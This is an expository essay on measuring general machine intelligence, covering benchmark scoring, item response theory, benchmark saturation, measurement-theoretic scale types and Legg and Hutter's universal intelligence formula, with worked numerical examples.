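# Measuring General Machine Intelligence Beyond Task Benchmarks

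## Scoring tasks and measuring abilities

Evaluation in artificial intelligence (AI) means testing what a system can do. Most evaluation today relies on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions, problems or simulated environments, called *items*, with a rule for scoring the results. A system's score on a given set of items is its *performance*. Performance depends on both the system and the items, so changing the items can change the score even when the system stays the same. For decades, researchers have also tried to measure a property that stays the same when the items change and that predicts success on problems new to the system. They usually call this property an *ability* or, in its broadest form, intelligence.

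José Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014) uses two old definitions of AI to distinguish *task-oriented* from *ability-oriented* evaluation. John McCarthy defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. Marvin Minsky defined it as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. A machine can meet Minsky's definition by doing the task without being intelligent, and most AI research has followed his definition. Task-oriented evaluation suits this research because it scores a system on the particular tasks it is meant to do. Ability-oriented, or general, evaluation tries to estimate properties of the system that should hold across tasks, including tasks its builders did not have in mind.

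### Three ways of scoring a task

A task-oriented score needs a set of items, a result for each item and a weight for each item. Hernández-Orallo writes the usual average as

performance = sum over all items of (weight of the item × expected result on the item)

where the weights add up to 1. The word "expected" allows for chance, because a system may answer the same question differently on two attempts. The tester chooses the items and the weights, and a tester who fears rare disasters may prefer the worst result to the average. Within this scheme Hernández-Orallo distinguishes human discrimination, problem benchmarks and peer confrontation.

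In human discrimination, people judge the system or serve as the comparison. In the Turing test, the most famous example, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and has to say which is which. Alan Turing proposed the game as a philosophical device for answering objections to machine intelligence, and others later turned it into contests such as the Loebner Prize, which began in 1991. At a 2014 event organised by the University of Reading, a chat program called Eugene persuaded a third of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations, and the organisers announced that a machine had passed. Hernández-Orallo objects that the game tests resemblance to humans, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence, and that it has no degrees between passing and failing. Human judges make sense where resemblance is the goal, as in the BotPrize, a contest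 for video-game characters that play convincingly like people.

Problem benchmarks fit the weighted average most directly, but developers can prepare for the items. If the set is small and public, a programmer can write what Hernández-Orallo calls a "big switch", a program that recognises which problem it faces and runs a ready-made solution. Such a program gets full marks but can't do anything else. The effect is usually milder. Researchers study the items and build what they learn into the system, so the score partly measures the researchers. Hernández-Orallo says the same of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and credits its team with the win. François Chollet goes further in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that developers can use training data to raise a system's skill. Keeping the items secret helps, as does generating new ones at test time,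 although it is hard to generate large numbers of realistic problems.

In peer confrontation, systems play matches against each other, as in computer chess or robot football. The difficulty depends on the opponents, and a rating method such as Elo converts wins and losses into scores that are relative to the field. If this year's entrants differ from last year's, nobody can tell whether the winner is better than the previous one unless some players took part in both years. But if the organisers keep old players in the competition to allow the comparison, newcomers can specialise in beating them. One competition tried to prevent specialisation by revealing the rules of each game only when play began. According to Hernández-Orallo, many of its good players would still have been helpless at Atari video games, and good Atari players would have been helpless in that competition. Widening the set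 of tasks makes a test gradually more general, but a system can do well on a fairly wide set and still be narrow.

### From performance to ability

Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property of an individual that lets it do well across a range of information-processing tasks. The ability is necessary for those tasks but need not be sufficient. Driving, for example, requires spatial ability, but spatial ability alone is not enough. Tasks are therefore the instruments meant to measure abilities. He also requires that a system recognize when to use an ability. Entrants in AI planning competitions plan very well, but they cannot tell when a new problem calls for planning, so researchers decide this for them and install a planning module where one is needed. In his view, such a system performs planning as a task but does not have it as an ability that it can apply to other tasks.

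Inferring an ability from a single task can be misleading, as the history of game-playing programs shows. Computers reached superhuman chess in the late 1990s. Hernández-Orallo points out in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that human-level Go took another 20 years and a completely different approach, so observers could have learned very little about Go from chess results, even though the games look similar.

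Nobody can observe an ability directly. It is a *latent variable*, a quantity that testers infer from results, and the inference needs a model that connects the two. Psychologists and educational testers have long used *item response theory* for this purpose, a family of models that give the probability of success from the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the item. The simplest member of the family is

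P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponential is 1 and the chance of success is one half. The chance approaches 1 as ability pulls ahead of difficulty, and approaches 0 as it falls behind. A system of ability 1 facing an item of difficulty 0 has a lead of 1 and succeeds with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. On an item of difficulty 2 it trails by 1, and the probability falls to 1/(1 + exp(1)), about 27%. Its performance has dropped by 46 percentage points and its ability is still 1. A second system of ability 2 completes the picture:

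| | Items of difficulty 0 | Items of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System of ability 1 | 73% | 27% |
| System of ability 2 | 88% | 50% |

If the weaker system's developer reports its score on the easy test and the stronger system's developer reports its score on the hard one, the published scores are 73% and 50%, and the weaker system ranks higher.

The formula can also be used to estimate ability from a score. A tester who sees 73% correct on items of difficulty 0 can solve for an ability of 1, then predict 27% on items of difficulty 2 before trying any of them. Ability is therefore more than a new name for the score, because it yields predictions about other items that testing could prove wrong.

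Fuller versions of the model add two numbers per item. One is a floor for lucky guesses, which would be 25% on a four-option multiple-choice question, and the other is a slope for how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Researchers normally estimate difficulty and ability together, using the results of a whole population of test-takers. Only the gap between ability and difficulty enters the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, which limits the arithmetic one can do with these numbers.

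Under the simple model, a system with more ability than another should do better on every set of items, apart from chance. Current AI systems seem to violate this. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics index of the research group Epoch AI, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat it on the group's software engineering index by 167 to 164. If this small difference is real, a single ability score for each system can't account for both results, so a tester has to either accept some error or give each system several ability scores.

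### Why general-purpose models made the difference pressing

Task-oriented evaluation was mostly good enough when each AI system did one job, but users of large language models decide what the task is. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a mathematical proof written in the style of a Shakespeare play, which no benchmark designer would have anticipated. Another of its examples is a general medical assistant. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, includes some from biology and medicine, but patients and doctors can bring such an assistant an open-ended variety of situations, and success on the tested ones does not establish success on the rest. Adding more tasks makes the sample larger but does not explain how to infer performance on untested cases from it.

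Benchmarks can also stop distinguishing the top models over time. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer differ by more than the statistical noise. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models on 60 language model benchmarks with the uncertainty of the scores, and found high or very high saturation in 29. Their index measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, so on some of the 29 the top models may still be well below the ceiling, and better models could score higher. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with larger test sets less so. Keeping the test set private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to be conclusive.

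The item response formula shows why saturation is a problem for measurement even when it reflects well on the models. Take two systems of ability 5 and 6, the same gap as in the table above. On items of difficulty 0 they score 99.3% and 99.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise on most tests. On items of difficulty 5 they score 50% and 73%. Akhtar and colleagues insist that saturation can mean that models have mastered the task. A valid test that every system passes has served its purpose, but it can't show which system is better.

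The usual response is to build a harder benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes how MMLU-Pro was introduced after leading models began to score about the same on the knowledge test MMLU, while LiveBench uses recent questions and Humanity's Last Exam uses deliberately difficult ones written by experts. According to the survey, these tests do not lie on a single scale of difficulty, and nobody has yet shown that benchmarks are losing their usefulness faster than they used to. Either way, scores on a new test can't be compared directly with scores on the old one.

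In mathematics, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* then assembled 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in the proof-checking language Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. If we assume, unrealistically, that all items within each test are equally hard and that both tests draw on the same ability, the simple model puts the open conjectures roughly seven units of difficulty above the Tier 4 problems. This figure is crude, since 3% amounts to two solved conjectures and the two tests make different demands, but it estimates how much harder the conjectures are, which the two percentages alone do not.

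Wang and colleagues conclude that evaluation of general-purpose systems should move from tasks to constructs, which are unobserved properties that explain a range of behaviour. They propose that testers first identify the constructs by asking experts or looking for patterns in test results. For the medical assistant, these might be communication and clinical reasoning. Testers would then write items that draw on one construct and as little as possible on others, and score them with item response theory. Finally, they would check whether the scores are stable and whether they predict anything that matters, for instance whether assistants with higher communication scores have more satisfied users.

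They prefer item response theory to counting correct answers because it predicts success on unseen items and puts systems that took different items on a common scale. The common scale is important when testers must keep replacing items that have leaked into training data. Their objection that counting weights easy and hard items equally is weaker, because in the one-number model above, if all systems take the same items, the count of correct answers contains everything the data can reveal about ability. Item response theory improves on counting when systems take different items, or when some items separate strong systems from weak ones better than others do.

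It is uncertain how much of this carries over to machines. Wang and colleagues write that a tester could "confidently predict" the assistant's performance from its constructs without testing specific tasks, but their evidence comes from people, whose measured traits do predict school grades and job outcomes. Following behavioural science, they assume that a small number of constructs also organises the behaviour of AI systems. They also list problems that rarely arise when testing people. Reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire hardly affects people's answers but can substantially change a language model's. It is also unclear what counts as one test-taker, since a model that has been fine-tuned or told to play a different character may or may not be the "same person" as the original. If ability estimates change with the wording of the prompt, they lack the stability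 that was the reason for wanting them.

### When a task score is enough

Task tests are still useful to a buyer who needs a system for one job. A hospital that wants software to flag fractures on X-rays should test it on X-rays like its own. Predicting its performance from an estimate of its general visual ability would add an inference that could be wrong. Wang and colleagues concede that a driving test is the sensible way to evaluate driving, and Hernández-Orallo considers task-specific evaluation right for applications in engineering, medicine and the military.

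The argument holds as long as the test items resemble the job and the job does not change. These conditions are somewhat easier to meet for people than for machines. Hernández-Orallo notes that an employer who tests a lorry driver's driving takes many other abilities for granted, such as understanding an order from the boss. Nobody can assume that a machine has these abilities, so a task test for a machine has to cover more of the job's circumstances than one for a person.

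*General Intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) describes two ways to measure a system that has no fixed job without tying the measure to particular tasks. One is to consider all possible tasks, in practice by averaging over them, which requires deciding how much each task counts. The other is to look for a single construct related to all tasks, as psychologists have done with human test scores. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, the tests that grade items by algorithmic complexity, and Chollet's measure of learning efficiency take the first approach, each averaging over a broad class of tasks with its own weights. The Epoch Capabilities Index and the search for a general factor in language model scores take the second. So do the profiles based on human cognitive abilities or on rated item demands, but they divide what tasks share into several abilities.

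## What makes a score a measurement

The arithmetic that people do with numbers is not always meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30, because zero on the Celsius scale does not mark an absence of heat. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and 140 is not twice 86. Claims that one AI system is twice as capable as another, or that AI improved more this year than last, face the same problem. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI evaluation has largely ignored this problem and outlines a theory to deal with it, drawing on mathematics, physics and psychology.

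### From an ordering to numbers

Perrier's outline centers on the representational theory of measurement, which David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky set out in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). In this theory, measurement starts with objects and the relations people can observe among them. For example, people can observe that one rod reaches at least as far as another, or that two rods laid end to end match a third. Measuring the rods means finding a rule, f, that gives each rod a number so that the relations among the numbers mirror those among the rods. Mathematicians call such a rule a homomorphism.

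For AI, Perrier takes the objects to be systems and the relation to be "at least as capable as". The rule then has to satisfy

system a is at least as capable as system b exactly when f(a) ≥ f(b)

A score represents capability if one system scores at least as high as another exactly when it is at least as capable. For a finite set of systems, such a score exists if and only if the relation "at least as capable as" satisfies two axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two systems, at least one is at least as capable as the other. Transitivity requires that if a is at least as capable as b, and b is at least as capable as c, then a is at least as capable as c. Both axioms are necessary because the ordering of numbers by size is complete and transitive.

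It is easy to define capability in a way that breaks an axiom. Suppose one system counts as more capable than another when it wins on most of three tests, and the tests rank systems A, B and C as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | A | B | C |
| Test 2 | B | C | A |
| Test 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose testers rank one AI system above another if it wins on at least two of three tests. A can then rank above B, B above C, and C above A, and no assignment of a single number to each system can represent this cycle. Requiring a win on every test removes the cycle, but then no two of these systems are comparable, which violates completeness, the condition that every pair can be ranked. Perrier lists such orderings among the open problems and suggests tying the relation to a stated set of tasks or using several dimensions.

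The same cycles occur in elections, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies voting theory to benchmarks by treating each criterion as a voter. One condition it considers is single-peakedness, which holds when the systems can be arranged in a line so that each criterion's ranking falls steadily in both directions from its top system. Under this condition, majority comparisons cannot produce a cycle if the number of criteria is odd and there are no ties. The three tests above violate the condition because each system comes last on one of them, and single-peakedness doesn't allow the system in the middle of the line to come last.

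A leaderboard that treats "no significant difference" as "equally capable" can also break transitivity, even when the underlying abilities are perfectly ordered. Suppose three systems score 70%, 72% and 74%, and differences under three points are within the noise. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first does not tie with the third.

### Four types of scale

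Many different sets of numbers can represent the same ordering. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. The AI examples in the table are Perrier's.

| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | What one can compare | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different | Type of neural network, coded 1, 2, 3 |
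| Ordinal | Any change that preserves order | Higher or lower | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number and add a constant | Sizes of differences | A hypothetical ability score from item response theory |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Ratios | Training time, energy use, number of parameters |

A statement is *meaningful* in the technical sense if no allowed change of scale can turn it from true to false. "Training A took twice as long as training B" is meaningful because it holds in both hours and minutes. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains, Stevens concluded that researchers should use only statistics that remain valid under the allowed changes.

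Averages of ordinal ratings do not survive them. Suppose graders rate answers as poor, adequate or excellent and code these levels as 1, 2 and 4. System A gives one poor and one excellent answer, and system B gives two adequate ones. Recoding the levels as 1, 3.5 and 4 keeps their order:

| | Levels | Mean with codes 1, 2, 4 | Mean with codes 1, 3.5, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Poor, excellent | 2.5 | 2.5 |
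| System B | Adequate, adequate | 2 | 3.5 |

B now leads instead of A, although neither system has changed. B has the higher average whenever the code for "adequate" exceeds 2.5, the midpoint between the other two codes, so anyone who reports the averages assumes something about how far apart the levels are. A's best answer is better than B's best regardless of that assumption.

The share of items solved is a count divided by a count, so a weighted average of such shares meaningfully describes performance on those items. It is doubtful as a measure of ability, because the same gain in ability adds more percentage points on some items than on others.

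Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal but did not want to ban averaging them. He admitted that doing so often "leads to fruitful results", with an error that depends on how unequal the intervals are. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go further and object to using his types to decide which statistics are appropriate, partly because the practice ignores later developments in data analysis. Their objection is reasonable for exploring data, but the comparison of A and B still depends on the spacing of the levels. A tester who wants to publish such an average can at least try several plausible codings and report whether the ranking changes.

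### The dispute over equal intervals

Perrier's table calls the interval-scaled ability score hypothetical, and for good reason. The simple item response formula is known as the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, and it depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. This makes it look like an interval scale. But one can replace each ability and each difficulty by its exponential, and the formula becomes

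P(success) = new ability / (new ability + new difficulty)

If each ability is replaced by its exponential and the formula is adjusted to compensate, every predicted probability stays the same, so both versions fit any data equally well. Systems with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale have abilities of 1, 2.72 and 7.39 on the new one. The two gaps between them were equal and are now 1.72 and 4.67. Any other order-preserving change to the scale also leaves the predictions the same, as long as the formula changes to compensate.

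Lord (1974) used this freedom in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*. In six sets of test data, harder items also tended to separate test-takers more sharply, and he found that a suitable transformation of the ability scale could remove this unwelcome correlation. *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012) describes the literature on the question as full of "confusing and contradictory statements", and accepts that item response theory gives interval scales only under the right conditions.

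Defenders of the interval reading can point to the odds of success, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. In the Rasch model, each one-unit step on the original scale multiplies these odds by 2.72, on every item and from every starting point. The claim that two systems improved their odds by the same factor is therefore meaningful and does not depend on the choice of scale. Saying that their ability grew by the same *amount* also requires the convention that equal factors count as equal amounts.

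Even the claim about odds requires the data to have a particular structure, which the theory of *additive conjoint measurement* describes. Luce and John Tukey introduced it in 1964 for attributes that can't be physically combined the way rods can be laid end to end. They asked whether the joint effect of two factors can be rescaled into a sum. Here the factors are a system's ability and an item's easiness, and the effect is the success rate. If the success rate can be rescaled this way, and some technical conditions hold, ability and easiness both have interval scales with a common unit.

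A consistent ranking is not enough for this, as some invented success rates show:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 45% | 50% | 60% |
| System 2 | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| System 3 | 58% | 70% | 80% |

Every item ranks the systems in the same order, and every system finds the items hard in the same order. Now suppose that some rescaling turns each rate into ability plus easiness. System 2 does better on item 1 than system 1 does on item 2 (55% against 50%), so

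ability 2 + easiness 1 > ability 1 + easiness 2

System 3 does better on item 2 than system 2 does on item 3 (70% against 65%), so

ability 3 + easiness 2 > ability 2 + easiness 3

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

ability 3 + easiness 1 > ability 1 + easiness 3

System 3 should therefore do better on item 1 than system 1 does on item 3. It does worse, 58% against 60%, so no additive scale fits the table. The table violates a condition called *double cancellation*.

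Perline, Wright and Wainer checked this condition on two sets of human data in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979). One covered 490 released convicts, with nine facts about their background, such as education and drug history, treated as test items. The other came from an intelligence test that Rasch had given to 1,094 Danish recruits. In the more demanding direction of the test, 24% of the testable three-by-three tables violated double cancellation in the parole data and 11% in the recruits' data. An earlier study by other researchers had found between 0.2% and 2.6% in different data. Perline, Wright and Wainer judged that the recruits' data fit well and the parole data poorly, but they could not say how many violations chance alone would produce. In both data sets, the ability estimates from Rasch's method correlated at 0.99 or higher with those from a method that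 searches for the best additive scale. Close agreement between two scaling methods is therefore weak evidence of equal intervals, since it also appeared in the parole data, where the additive structure failed.

The psychologist Joel Michell argued in 2000 that psychometrics was a "pathological science" because it assumed that mental attributes are quantities, never tested the assumption and disguised the omission. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied that researchers test item response models all the time and often reject them. Such a test covers several assumptions at once, including that there is one latent variable and that the model's curve has the right shape, but scientists rarely get to test a hypothesis in isolation. Borsboom and Mellenbergh also denied that a real quantity must produce additive data. For example, clever test-takers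 may find item A harder than item B because they read too much into A, while weaker test-takers find B harder, and both items can still be informative about intelligence.

Their reply answers the charge of negligence but does not solve the problem of the exponential scale, because a test of fit cannot distinguish between two versions of a model that make the same predictions. In AI evaluation, a well-fitting model can therefore justify predictions about new items, but it does not by itself justify claims about how much ability has grown. Ratio claims also require a non-arbitrary zero, though the designers of one method of rating item demands do claim a ratio scale for their levels.

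### Reliability, validity and invariance

A score's scale type determines which arithmetic is meaningful. Psychologists also check whether the score is stable, whether it measures the intended property, and whether it means the same thing for everyone tested.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a score stays the same when the system has not changed. Testers estimate it by repeating the test or by comparing scores from two halves of the items. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports both for a benchmark with 25 ranked entries. Splitting the tasks in two gave a reliability of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and scores from different random seeds correlated at 0.98 or more. This stability comes from averaging, as only 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict under all three seeds. Reliability coefficients also depend on which systems are tested. If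 the systems range from very weak to very strong, the coefficient can be close to 1 even when the test cannot separate neighbours in the ranking.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, and a reliable test can lack it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about how language models tend to behave and put each item to each of 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five traits with reliabilities of at least 0.93. He then had 151 people rate what the models wrote in response to ordinary requests. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average. For guardedness, the trait on which the human ratings were most reliable, the correlation was −0.14. The questionnaire measures something stable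 about how models describe themselves, but those descriptions mostly don't match how they behave. His traits are dispositions rather than abilities, but an ability test can also be reliable without being valid, for example when models reach the answers by a shortcut.

*Measurement invariance* means that a score has the same meaning in different groups. In item response terms, a human and an AI system with the same ability should have the same chance of success on each item. If long multiplication is easy for machines and hard for people, and folding laundry is the opposite, the two groups' totals depend on the mix of items and cannot show which group is more able. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) discusses the objection that difficulty works so differently in the two groups that a common scale is "wishful thinking". It adds that the human side of the scale is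 also unreliable, because even large international school tests underrepresent the variety of the world's population.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared people and language models directly, with the models as raters rather than test-takers. People had already scored a collection of social media comments for hatefulness, using a ten-question instrument built with Rasch methods. Nine language models answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments, and Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a single scale to the models' answers and compared it with the human one. The two scales put the comments in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but the intervals between the questions differed. The questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further from the milder ones on the models' scale, so a comment had to be more hateful before the models endorsed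 them.

A score also needs a reference point. A *norm-referenced* score gives a position within a comparison group. IQ, for example, sets the population average at 100, and Elo ratings work similarly. A *criterion-referenced* score compares the test-taker with a fixed standard, as a driving test does. Norm-referenced scores stay the same if every system improves equally, so they cannot show that the whole field has advanced. An item response score can be either kind. It is norm-referenced if its zero is set at the average of the systems tested. If it is tied to a fixed set of items, it is criterion-referenced and can be used to identify which items a system solves half the time.

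### What Perrier's proposal settles

Perrier proposes that anyone making a claim about measurement should declare four things: the objects and the observed relations among them, the numerical system, the rule that maps one to the other, and the changes to the numbers that leave their meaning intact. For a leaderboard built on pairwise wins, the objects are the systems, the relation is "wins at least half of the comparisons against", the rule assigns ranks, and any order-preserving change is allowed. This declaration makes clear that the leaderboard does not support a claim that the top system is twice as good as the tenth. Declaring all four takes little work and would expose many unsupported comparisons.

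Perrier also defines an "AI observable", which he hopes will expose vague notions such as "understanding". An observable is a measurable function from the possible states of an AI system to the real numbers, which roughly means that one can assign a probability to the score falling in any given range. The definition makes it possible to do statistics with a score, but it has no bearing on whether the score measures understanding, because the number of commas in a system's answers is a measurable function too.

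Most of the rest is what Perrier calls a "programme". He gives transitivity and similar axioms as examples, but does not state a full set of axioms for capability, prove that a scale follows from them or test them on data. The ratio scales he considers uncontroversial, such as energy use and training time, measure the resources that go into a system. He writes that finding the right scale type for capability itself is still a major theoretical challenge.

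### Checks on AI data

Other researchers have checked some of the axioms, mostly for other purposes. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had the language model GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of 20 models in pairs. Its verdicts on single questions sometimes formed cycles, but cycles in the models' overall win rates were rare, and the inconsistency was greatest among models of similar strength. A real ordering with noise would produce roughly this pattern. The common shortcut of comparing every model with one fixed baseline worked much worse, since only 20% of the models kept the same rank when each of the 20 served as the baseline in turn. In the teammates benchmark, the higher-ranked entry won 294 of 300 head-to-head comparisons on tasks that both could solve alone. This result and the rarity of cycles in overall win rates both support an ordinal scale for a given set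 of tasks and a given way of judging them.

Studies of whether a model's own choices are transitive bear on whether its preferences are consistent, not on whether models can be ordered by capability. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), for instance, found cycles in Llama 4's choices between severe moral violations.

Evidence on the Rasch model is harder to interpret. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) starts from the mathematical result that the Rasch model must be true if the number of correct answers contains all the information about a single ability and some further conditions hold. Success on any two items should then correlate positively across AI models, and the method flags items that break this pattern as probably faulty. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) also searches for bad items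 by assuming that one ability dominates, on the grounds that language models all learn by predicting internet text. Both methods can help find wrong answer keys. But a tester who deletes items because they don't fit a statistical model can't then cite the good fit of the remaining items as evidence for that model, unless the deleted items have a fault that someone can confirm independently, such as a wrong answer in the key.

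*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) made a preliminary check of whether abilities are on a ratio scale, using 12 language models and a measure of difficulty based on complexity, which depends on the choice of a reference machine. On a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should only multiply all abilities by a constant, as in converting kelvin to another absolute temperature scale. The paper correlated the abilities obtained with different machines. However, a correlation is perfect whenever the values lie on a rising straight line, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do, so even a perfect correlation could not distinguish a ratio scale from an interval scale.

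Published composite scores raise a more basic problem of invariance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though all the answers stayed the same.

A direct test of equal intervals would apply double cancellation to the success rates of AI systems. Measurement error makes this test difficult with people. *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) tested a statistical method for handling that error. Perline and his co-authors had to pool people with equal total scores, because nobody can give one person the same item many times and get independent answers. A language model can answer the same item in any number of fresh conversations. The models in Contreras's study did so 30 times,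 but that would leave a standard error of about 9 percentage points on a success rate near 50%, too large to detect the violation in the invented table above. Separating 58% from 60% at two standard errors would take nearly 5,000 answers per cell, which is feasible for short questions but expensive for long agentic tasks.

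## Average success over all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) extended the weighted average of task results to every environment that a computer could simulate, the largest set they considered reasonable, with weights that depend on how simple each environment is. They started from definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts, and summarized what these had in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed the parts of that sentence mathematically in their formula.

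### Agents, environments and rewards

The *agent* is the system under test, and the *environment* is whatever it interacts with. On each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. AI researchers call this setting reinforcement learning. A tester can't explain a goal in words to every possible machine, so the reward has to convey it.

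In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can notice and change its guess.

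Comparing agents by total reward requires deciding how much early reward counts. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per turn from the start, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns their totals are 90 and 36, and the explorer only catches up at turn 640. The usual remedy is to shrink each reward by a fixed factor for every turn of delay. But a factor of 0.95 limits an agent's foresight to about 20 turns, and for any fixed factor, some tasks require looking further ahead. Legg and Hutter instead require the total reward in every environment to be at most 1, and let each environment determine how that reward is spread over time. An agent's expected total reward in any environment then lies between 0 and 1.

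### Kolmogorov complexity and the formula

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. The program runs on a chosen computer called the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it. The complexity of an environment, K, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The environment may still behave randomly, as the coin game does, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.

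The formula is

universal intelligence = sum over all computable environments of (2^(−K) × the agent's expected total reward)

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of less than a millionth. No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1 and the score lies between 0 and 1.

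Legg and Hutter justify weighting simple environments more heavily by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. Similarly, many hypotheses fit what an agent has seen so far in an unfamiliar environment. Under this weighting, agents that favor simple hypotheses do better on average.

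A complex environment can be easy. For example, its behaviour may be intricate, but if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, an agent can succeed by doing nothing.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It weights every computable environment consistent with its experience by 2^(−K) and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it, so it serves as an upper bound.

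### A specialist and a generalist

A toy version with three environments shows what the weights do. In the first, one of several buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches actions. The third is chess. The complexities and rewards are invented, and real programs for these environments would be much longer.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
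|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Switching pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the specialist averages 0.53 and the generalist 0.47. With Legg and Hutter's weights, the specialist scores 0.3/4 + 0.3/8 + 1.0/64 = 0.128, and the generalist scores 0.7/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/64 = 0.252. The specialist's perfect chess adds less than 0.016 to its total. The specialist would outscore the generalist only if chess had a complexity of two bits or less.

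Legg and Hutter make the same argument about Deep Blue, which they compare with a very basic learner. The learner keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, usually repeats the best one and tries a random action 10% of the time. It can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments, while Deep Blue only plays chess, so the learner gets the higher score. They similarly rank a learner that remembers two steps above one that remembers a single step, and a learner that also plans two steps ahead higher still. They argue for these rankings informally and don't calculate the scores. A bigger table also takes longer to fill, so the learner with more memory could earn less in environments that give most of their reward early.

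The weights also limit what one can predict from the score. An agent that fails completely in an environment of 20 bits loses less than a millionth of a point. If a description of chess took 1,000 bits, the weight of chess would be about 10^-301. A high score therefore implies success in most simple environments, as Legg and Hutter say, but does not guarantee success in any particular complex one. This makes universal intelligence a measure of performance on an enormous set of items rather than of an ability.

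### A definition that nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate the exact score of any real system, because the formula sums over infinitely many environments and uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate for every input. Running candidate programs can turn up shorter and shorter descriptions of an object, but in general we can't prove that we have found the shortest, because some candidates keep running without revealing whether they will ever stop.

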